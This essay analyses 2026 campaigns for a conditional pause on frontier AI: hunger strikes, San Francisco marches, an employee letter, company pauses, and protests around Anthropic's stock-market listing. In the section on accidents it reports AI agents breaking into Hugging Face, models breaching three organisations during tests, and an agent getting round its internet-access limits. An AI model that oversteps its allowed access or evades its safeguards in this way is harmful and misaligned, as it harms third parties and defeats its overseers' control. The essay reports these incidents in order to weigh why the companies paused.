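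Trazzi appealed to the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything they could to stop the race to build more powerful AI. He also asked Hassabis to publicly promise a conditional pause, a demand Trazzi later took to the San Francisco marches of 2026. Sheremet asked the major companies to pause frontier development.

In a hunger strike, unlike the usual office protest, nearly all the harm falls on the protester. Two men sitting outside kept nobody from working, so they caused almost no disruption. They hoped that the people who had to walk past them might feel responsible for what happened or start to ask questions inside. A fast also threatens to make the company look callous, and this threat grows as the striker weakens. Trazzi stopped early for good medical reasons, which ended that threat in his case.

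The company did not make the promise Trazzi had asked for while he was fasting, and it released Gemini 3 Pro two months later.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis came closer to it. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and every country would pause too, giving society and regulators time to catch up. He said he thought so, and that he had long hoped the world's best scientists would take the last steps towards human-level AI together, in an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

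Campaigners had reason to welcome the answer, but it fell short of what Trazzi had asked for. Hassabis was saying what he would advocate in a hypothetical case, and did not commit Google to anything. Chang's condition was also harder to meet than Trazzi's, because it included every country, while Trazzi's depended only on the other major companies. There is no sign that the fast prompted the reply, since Hassabis had long favoured international collaboration. At most, the protesters outside his office had helped make the question one an interviewer would ask.

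### Asking for a promise to be kept

The legislators demanded much less than the hunger strikers did, which helped their letter in two ways. Google had signed the commitments itself, so it could hardly call the demand unreasonable and had to argue that it was keeping them. Legislators could also sign without supporting a pause. Politicians from more than ten parties signed, including the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne and the Green Siân Berry, who would probably not have agreed on a pause.

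It was also cheap to grant, like the safety report in the invented figures for an AI company. A conditional pause would cost far more once it took effect, but almost nothing until then. A chief executive who thinks his rivals will never agree is therefore tempted to announce one, and campaigners will find it hard to count the announcement as a victory.

Relying on a company's own promises also has a drawback, because a company that gets into trouble over one commitment may word the next more loosely or decline to sign it. PauseAI could invoke Paragraph VIII only because Google had accepted it before anyone was likely to hold the company to it. Miller drew a similar conclusion, telling TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed "real regulation".

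Keeping the promise also would not have slowed the work that PauseAI ultimately wants to stop. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an established set of hacking exercises, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google published that result with the model and put Gemini 3 into its search engine the same day.

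## The 2026 marches for a conditional pause, and the answers of employees and chief executives

Six months after his fast outside Google DeepMind, Michaël Trazzi took the demand for a conditional pause to San Francisco. His campaign, Stop the AI Race, demands only that every major AI company's chief executive publicly promise to stop if the others credibly do. The organisers thought some chief executives were already close to making this promise. In its call for a second march, Stop The AI Race (2026) cited remarks made at Davos by Hassabis and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The call also cited OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing if another lab gets closer to AGI.

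Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on dangerous models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It weakened that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

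Anthropic's old promise depended only on its own safeguards, so the company might have had to stop while its rivals carried on. Under the new policy, those rivals are a reason to keep going, and a conditional pause is meant to remove that reason. Two days before the first march, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, linked it to the policy change.

### From the chief executives to City Hall

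Stop the AI Race held three marches in 2026, and one of its organisers spoke at a national walkout that another group called in October.

| Date | Where | Main audience | Estimates of the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Chief executives | Dozens to nearly 200 |
| Saturday 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Chief executives | Low hundreds to about 400 |
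| Thursday 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | The mayor and the city's supervisors | About two dozen to "dozens" |
| Tuesday 20 October | OpenAI, and rallies elsewhere | Congress | About two dozen at OpenAI |

Campbell reported dozens of people at the March protest, while 189 had registered on Stop The AI Race's event page. Trazzi afterwards claimed nearly 200 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. That may be true, and it shows how small the earlier ones were. The July estimates vary too. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, put the crowd in the low hundreds. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle, and Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gave about 400.

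Sloan wrote that he came because the march had a clear objective that companies could conceivably meet, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Thirteen groups took part. Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. Marchers complained about rising rents, lost jobs and environmental damage as well as the risk of extinction.

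In April, Transformer had argued that protests built on such a hedged demand could "only rally so many people". The July coalition was one way round that problem, but it meant a chief executive could not tell how many of the protesters the promise would satisfy.

By July Trazzi had added China to the condition. The Hindustan Times reports that the campaign wanted an international agreement to pause the training of larger and more capable models. People could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work.

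The September march instead targeted the city government. It ended at City Hall, where protesters asked Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in San Francisco. Trazzi had explained the change in a post two days earlier. He wrote that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both called over the previous week for the government to help slow frontier development, and that the campaign would ask local authorities to step in because the federal government had not responded.

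His explanation is reasonable, but the campaign was taking up new demands before it had won its earlier one. Amodei and Altman had asked for rules that would slow everyone down, and neither had promised to stop if the others did. The new demands were also harder to sum up than the one that had attracted Sloan. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, the marchers wanted a global treaty and called on employees to leave their jobs. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen people, though the organisers had given little notice and chosen a working morning. They may have picked the day for its audience, since Altman and Amodei were speaking at Dreamforce, a business conference that had brought about 43,000 people to the city.

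State legislators made a similar demand without being asked by the marchers. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, they called on all frontier laboratories to jointly negotiate and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They described this as an addition to state, federal and international action.

The October walkout targeted Congress. Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched in August, organised rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in the Bayview district, some with signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Max Blair of Stop the AI Race was one of the speakers. The protesters wanted development to stop until the public and Congress had set limits,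 regardless of what other companies did.

### Reaching the staff

Holding the two marches on Saturdays meant that they could keep few people from their work, but it made it easier for employees to join. *You should come to the AI protest*, a post written before the July march, tried to persuade them to come. It argued that company staff, unlike nurses, artists and climate campaigners, could say that they were building these systems and still wanted them to slow down. For those afraid of standing out, it suggested that a group of ten colleagues could each agree to come only if the others did. It said that Californian law gives employees some protection for political activity, but admitted that they ran some risk. The Financial Express reported that people who worked in AI did march in July, but not how many or for whom they worked.

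An earlier proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, suggested first surveying employees at the frontier labs to find out whether they would sign any version of a conditional pledge to stop work. A strike by enough researchers would put pressure on the companies by disrupting their work more than any march could, because the companies can't easily replace them. There is no sign that such a strike was ever organised.

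Employees took a milder form of collective action by publishing a letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026), on 28 July. Its 1,134 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. A copy of the signatory list posted by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison.

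The letter warned that AI might soon take over much of AI research, after which capabilities could improve faster than people could understand or control them. This process, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). But the letter did not ask any company to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign it without believing the time to act had come, and that it referred to "pacing" instead of a pause.

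Seventy of the first signatories added public comments, many of which express fear of a race that nobody can leave. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams had to sprint every few months to prevent new risks and would eventually hit problems that needed more time. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years testing what AI models could do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Swante Scholz, also of Google, worried that his own company was feeding the race. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown. None of the four mentions the marches or a particular accident.

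Others signed for more cautious reasons. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought the letter was valuable mainly because people at different companies, and in China, could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is therefore hard to count the letter as employees putting pressure on their managers, who were asking the government for the same thing. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the executives who signed, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not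 Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomed the letter but called a pause button "wholly inadequate", arguing that the problem was the industry's aim of replacing human labour.

At least one signatory, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. Like the three GE engineers, he made his departure public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the resignation with taking safety concerns into the mainstream, and says his argument holds whether or not it was part of an orchestrated campaign. Anthropic could replace one employee, so any effect on the company came through publicity.

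### What the companies said, promised and paused

Anthropic came closest to the marchers' demand in June, before the July march. Its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote in a post that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. If there were systems to verify that others had stopped, it added, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" when other leading developers did so. Sloan thought the post reflected the spirit of the campaign's demand. Trazzi replied on the campaign's website that expecting to do something is different from committing to it.

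The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and a government agency that could block dangerous ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI then backed the idea of an international body to oversee AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*.

On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry should slow down until safety research could catch up. He proposed to start with independent evaluators working inside AI companies, then have laboratories in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and eventually bring in other countries, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expressed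 support. By early December, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had announced that it was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators.

Both companies also temporarily stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI said that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use. By early December it had nonetheless released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

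Amodei disclosed Anthropic's longest delay on 30 November, in the second part of his essay. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. The company also barred any new model that advanced the frontier from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wanted Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on everyone.

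Competition limits what a company will do alone. Anthropic imposed a six-week delay on itself, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it was ready to accept if its rivals had to wait too. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. If that means three months, the delay used up about half of a typical lead. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

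By early December the companies had spoken in favour of slowing down, pledged to let inspectors in, and temporarily paused some work. None of their chief executives appears to have made the promise that the marchers wanted. The embedded evaluators could one day help to check whether a company had stopped, but agreeing to host them doesn't oblige a company to stop. Each pause applied to one company, which decided for itself when to resume. Amodei also rejected the wider aim in his second essay, writing that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

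### Marches, employees or accidents

Street protest, employees and the summer's accidents could each explain why the companies moved. In the most serious accident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. The break-in began on the day of the second march, when nobody outside could have known about it. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

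| Date in 2026 | Type of event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Company | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |
| 21 March | Protest | First march |
| June | Company | Anthropic says it expects it would pause if others verifiably did; Amodei calls for binding tests |
| 11 July | Protest | Second march |
| 11–13 July | Accident | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees | Letter with 1,134 signatures |
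| 30 July | Accident | Anthropic discloses three breaches |
| 18 August | Company | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | Company | Anthropic announces a pause in some riskier training |
| Early September | Employees | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Company | Amodei's first pacing essay, soon followed by Altman's pledge |
| 17 September | Protest | Third march |
| 20 September | Accident | An OpenAI agent gets round limits on its internet access |
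| By 25 September | Company | OpenAI pauses more of its work on its most capable models |
| 20 October | Protest | National walkout |
| 30 November | Company | Amodei discloses the six-week delay |

The marches are the weakest of the three explanations. If they had swayed the companies, the biggest concessions should have come after the largest march, in July. The companies did act in August, but OpenAI had just discovered that its agents had attacked another company, which is a much stronger reason to stop training. In September, Amodei published his essay five days before a march that drew a few dozen people. The campaign may have influenced the wording of the Anthropic Institute's June statement, which followed the first march. But Hassabis had said something similar in January, before any march, and the Financial Express noted in July that the companies had not directly answered the campaign.

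The employees are more likely than the marchers to have influenced what the companies said. The title of Amodei's essay echoes the employees' letter, published six weeks earlier, and he adopted their word "pace" while rejecting the marchers' word "pause". But he had signed the letter himself, so the phrase may have suited him from the start. Still, the letter lowered what Luders calls the concession cost, because a chief executive who knows that hundreds of his staff want the option of slowing down has less reason to fear that they will leave if he does.

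Amodei described another way staff can influence a company. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a few sought-after researchers choosing between job offers can influence a company more than several hundred protesters can, but he was praising his own company's strategy and is not a neutral source.

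The accidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. The August pause came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Press reports differ on which actions by OpenAI's own systems led to the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites.

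Accidents explain less of what Anthropic did. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the six-week delay, although he has an interest in saying so. Both companies had also called for outside controls in June, before the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) links the employees' letter to alarm over the attack, but the letter appeared only twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its organisers, including the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had probably begun work earlier. The attack may have brought the letter more signatures and news coverage.

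### Why no company will go first

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. The invented AI company from the beginning is in this position because pausing alone would cost it ten times as much as pausing with its rivals, and if only they paused, it could take their customers.

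The campaign replies that its demand already allows for this. "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop," Trazzi told the July crowd. A company that made a conditional promise could still restart in secret once everyone had stopped, so the demand includes the word "credibly".

Trazzi and the companies disagree about whether agreement or verification should come first. Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to a conditional pause, "I think we can enforce" it. The employees who signed the letter and the Anthropic Institute want a way to verify a pause to exist before anyone has to rely on it. The companies have a point, since a promise that depends on credible pauses elsewhere has no force while nobody can verify one. But this also makes the promise easy to give now. Executives who still refuse may object to a pause itself, as Amodei does, or fear that campaigners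 would later claim the condition had been met.

Competition law gives them another reason, or at least another excuse, for caution. Rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, advise laboratories on how to reduce this risk. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google who signed the employees' letter, also named antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination.

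*An easy coordination problem* doubts that the obstacles are so great for the people involved. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI could be extremely dangerous, and the post asks what would stop them from agreeing to a pause and persuading others to help police it. It accepts that they would also need China's leader, and jokingly asks whether none of them has his phone number. This underrates how hard it is to check what happens in another country's data centres. The criticism is fairer when applied to the American companies, which could try to reach an agreement among themselves first.

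Foreign competition is the harder objection. "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" the economist Christian Catalini asked when the employees' letter appeared. Since July, Trazzi has answered that China must stop too. Amodei wrote that American labs were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so they could pause for weeks but would lose their lead in a long pause. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Some of the employees were more hopeful, including Michael Thiessen of Google, who wrote that China had shown a desire to work together on safety.

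### The White House and Congress

The Trump administration did not want binding limits either. It had argued that international rules on AI would handicap the United States against China, The Next Web reports. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no government body can enforce it.

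That left Congress, where Amodei's proposals faced criticism from both directions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had explained how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could stop it. He also thought rules designed around the largest labs would help them keep out competitors. Representative Greg Casar of Texas thought the proposals were far too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Their bill was closer to what Stop AI wants than to a conditional pause, because it would require American companies to stop whether or not anyone else did.

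## Anthropic's stock-market debut: protest aimed at investors

The marchers of 2026 mostly addressed chief executives and politicians, but in November some activists also appealed to investors because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Antinuclear groups had also targeted investors when they blocked the New York Stock Exchange in 1979. The utilities they opposed could not build without borrowing, whereas Anthropic already had more money than it had been able to spend.

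### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms, although Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, places the listing on the New York Stock Exchange. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock-market debut. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of these shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), so Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees. It raised another $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

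Reports put the company's value anywhere from $1 trillion to $2 trillion because they use prices from different moments and count different shares. A "fully diluted" value includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive but that don't exist yet. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives the value at the end of the first day both with and without these shares. The other rows in the table below apply the same share counts to the earlier prices.

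| Moment | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.08 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.46 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

### What the prospectus told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Anthropic's appeared on 26 October and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

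Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company thought the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

Anthropic also listed regulation, public opposition and activism among its risks. It said its positions on sensitive issues could provoke a backlash from customers, governments, employees and advocacy groups, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Some of the risk came from people who found the company too cautious. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic feared political retaliation for its views on safety, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to allow some military uses of its models.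 The company also told investors that opponents of data centres had become better organised and might single out projects connected with it, as TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports.

These passages show that Anthropic's lawyers thought of activism, but they are weak evidence that activism had changed anything. Companies list every risk they can think of because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue later. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that Blaine Townsend, who runs responsible investing at the wealth manager Bailard, wanted more than "risk factors written to protect against liability".

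The prospectus advertised what many protesters feared most, recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads RSI as the core of the business plan, since Anthropic claimed that it would lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down on its own. A campaigner who warns investors that Anthropic is close to RSI may therefore be repeating a reason to buy the shares.

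### The protests of 17 to 19 November

Stop AI, the group that had blocked OpenAI's doors, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 17 November, two days before the listing. Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment from KALW (*Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week*, 2026).

The next day the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement that called for curbs on Anthropic's political influence and condemned its pursuit of RSI. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and several Nobel laureates. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about RSI while boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage". He asked prospective investors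 to consider whether the return was worth risking their families' lives.

One person's refusal to buy Anthropic's shares changes nothing, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone gains no financial protection by staying out. Mowshowitz jokes that in that event Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Tegmark's appeal could work only if it persuaded so many large investors that Anthropic ran short of money.

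On 19 November, two groups held separate protests at the headquarters. Ban RSI wanted a worldwide ban on AI systems that build other AI systems, and its speakers included former employees of AI companies. Later in the day, members of Stop AI blocked the entrance. Police arrested four people at the request of the building's owner and gave them citations, according to Katsuyama. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) puts attendance at more than 100. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*, relaying a Guardian report, gives about three dozen by 11 a.m.

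The San Francisco protesters chose the day more to gain publicity than to deter investors. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, told reporters that "it literally doesn't matter whether they invest", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. He wanted the company to lobby governments and work with its competitors for a ban.

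In New York about 30 people protested outside Nasdaq's building in Times Square, and the organisers said that police arrested several of them. The protesters came from a different movement. One organiser, Stop Funding Billionaires, argued that Wall Street had changed its rules so that large AI companies would enter workers' retirement funds soon after listing, and that insiders could then sell while those funds took the losses. Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* quotes an arrested protester who wanted a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout when the bubble burst. This argument appeals to investors' own interests, so it could reach people who have never worried about extinction. It conflicts with Ban RSI's argument, though, because it relies on the prediction that Anthropic will fail, and Ban RSI fears that Anthropic will succeed.

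### Why the share price can't measure the protests

The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price and closed 17 percent above it. Neither the fall during the day nor the overall gain shows what effect the protests had. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day. Some buyers also sold quickly to take a profit. Researchers who measure an event's effect on a share price usually compare it with the share's earlier movements, but a newly listed share has none.

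The fall during the day also took no money from Anthropic, which had sold its shares at $83 the evening before. Protesters could have cost it money only by lowering that price, and each dollar off would have cost it about $956 million. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), investors' estimates of Anthropic's value did fall in the preceding weeks, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, then to about $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Both reductions have ordinary financial explanations and came before the week of protests. Anthropic charged more than the $70 to $78 it had planned, and investors ordered about six times as many shares as it was selling, enough to replace any buyers the protests put off.

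### Why a utility was easier to starve

The utility that led the Seabrook project went bankrupt after investors stopped lending to it. Its lenders could earn at most a modest, regulated return, so they had reason to worry about any delay or hostile ruling. Opponents could seek both at public hearings.

People who buy Anthropic's shares accept that they might lose everything, because no commission limits their possible gains. By the time activists turned to investors, the company also needed them much less than a utility with a half-built reactor did. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion. After the listing it had about $230 billion and probably won't need to sell shares again, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

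The company's weak point is its commitment to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, under contracts it mostly can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 to $64 billion a year, while its revenue in the twelve months to September was $35 billion. Revenue is growing fast, but it depends on how much customers use, while most of the computing bill is fixed. Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default. Campaigners who want to worry its lenders might therefore do better to target its customers first.

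The same contracts make a pause more expensive, because Anthropic would still owe the money if it stopped training new models. The Seabrook utility would similarly have lost its investment by cancelling its plant, but Anthropic could still use the computers to run its existing models for customers.

### What a listing gives activists

A listed company must publish its results every quarter and tell investors promptly about important events. Activists have already used such disclosures. The Future of Life Institute took some of its best evidence from Anthropic's prospectus, quoting its statement that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI.

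Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Honeywell's chairman closed the 1970 meeting before protesters could force a vote, but Anthropic's founders would not need to do that. According to Mowshowitz, they jointly control one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, although they own only about 10 percent of the company. Google and Amazon hold shares without votes. The founders could defeat a proposal for a conditional pause even if every other shareholder backed it.

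A shareholder proposal can embarrass managers even if it loses. In 2024 more than a third of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a trade union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI. Activists will probably have to wait to file a proposal at Anthropic, which has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company. Under the federal rule in force in 2025, a shareholder had to hold $25,000 of stock for a year, or less stock for longer, before filing. If that rule still applies, someone who bought on the first day of trading can't file until November 2027.

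Investors could sue without the founders' consent. They can sue a listed company that misled them and cost them money, though the 93 pages of warnings make that harder. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over that balance if together they own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the first day's closing price, $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares, which many current and former employees could afford between them. They would probably lose such a suit, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, but they might obtain internal documents during the case.

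There is no sign that anyone has brought such a case. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy organisations have sued Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. But people harmed or threatened by a company could bring that kind of suit whether or not it was listed.

Activists could also ask pension funds not to buy the shares, and Stop Funding Billionaires has begun to argue for this publicly. Many of these funds track an index and buy whatever is in it, so the campaign would have to persuade trustees to change their funds' rules, which is slow.

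The listing also adds to the pressure on Anthropic to keep developing AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worried at the San Francisco protest that public shareholders would push the company to protect its lead. Employees have a similar interest because their wealth depends on the share price. Nearly all 5,300 of them are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. That wealth could also make some of them braver, since they can afford to resign.

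### The hunger strikes at Anthropic's door

Four days after the listing, Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old who had previously protested outside OpenAI, began a hunger strike in front of Anthropic's headquarters. Guido Reichstadter had done the same there a year earlier, starting on 1 September 2025 and taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He gave Anthropic a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, but the company continued to develop it. Reichstadter was still there two weeks later, when The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) described him coaching one of the London strikers by video call.

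Callender said he would stop if any one of eight conditions came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists them:

1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research and training, and spends at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI development.
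4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI in the United States.
5. He decides that his time would be better spent on something else.
6. Someone produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health passes limits that he has set for himself.

Anthropic controls only the first two. The first would cost almost nothing to carry out, though it might frighten customers away, and Callender could point out that Anthropic had just given its investors much the same warning. Like PauseAI's campaign over Google's safety reports, this demand holds a company to its own words. The second would cost Anthropic about $184 billion in cash alone. The last four let Callender stop without admitting defeat, which is sensible for someone risking his life, but they also give Anthropic a reason to wait.

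A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day according to Pho (2026), *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. So Anthropic had met neither of the conditions it could have met, and it does not appear to have responded to them publicly. If Anthropic adds the warning, Callender plans to take the same demand to OpenAI.

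People who worry about AI disagree over such tactics. Pho describes a gap between how urgent they say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Supporters of these tactics can argue that people who expect a catastrophe but only hold signs don't seem to believe their own warnings. Others, such as PauseAI US, insist on staying within the law, though a fast on a public pavement need not break it. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's staff can still be persuaded. David Krueger, an AI professor who spoke at the protest on 19 November, said that some Anthropic employees had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". If he is right, a hunger striker at the door may upset the staff without changing their minds, because many already believe that AI could kill everyone and think this is why Anthropic should build it first.

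## Data centres: where AI companies need land, power and local permission

Protesters outside an AI company's offices can rarely appeal to an official with the power to stop its work, but people who live near a planned data centre often can. Data centres are the warehouses full of computers where frontier models run, and the largest use more than a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a typical nuclear plant produces. Like a nuclear plant, a data centre needs approval from several public bodies.

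| What the site needs | Who can usually refuse it |
|---|---|
| Land zoned for industry | A township board, city council or county, and sometimes the voters |
| Water | The local water utility, or a state agency if the site draws on a river or wells |
| A connection to the grid | The utility or the regional grid operator |
| An electricity tariff, the rates and terms for very large users | The state utility commission |
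| Air permits for its own gas generators | The state environmental agency |

These officials can ask about noise, pipes and power lines, but none of them licenses the models that the computers will train.

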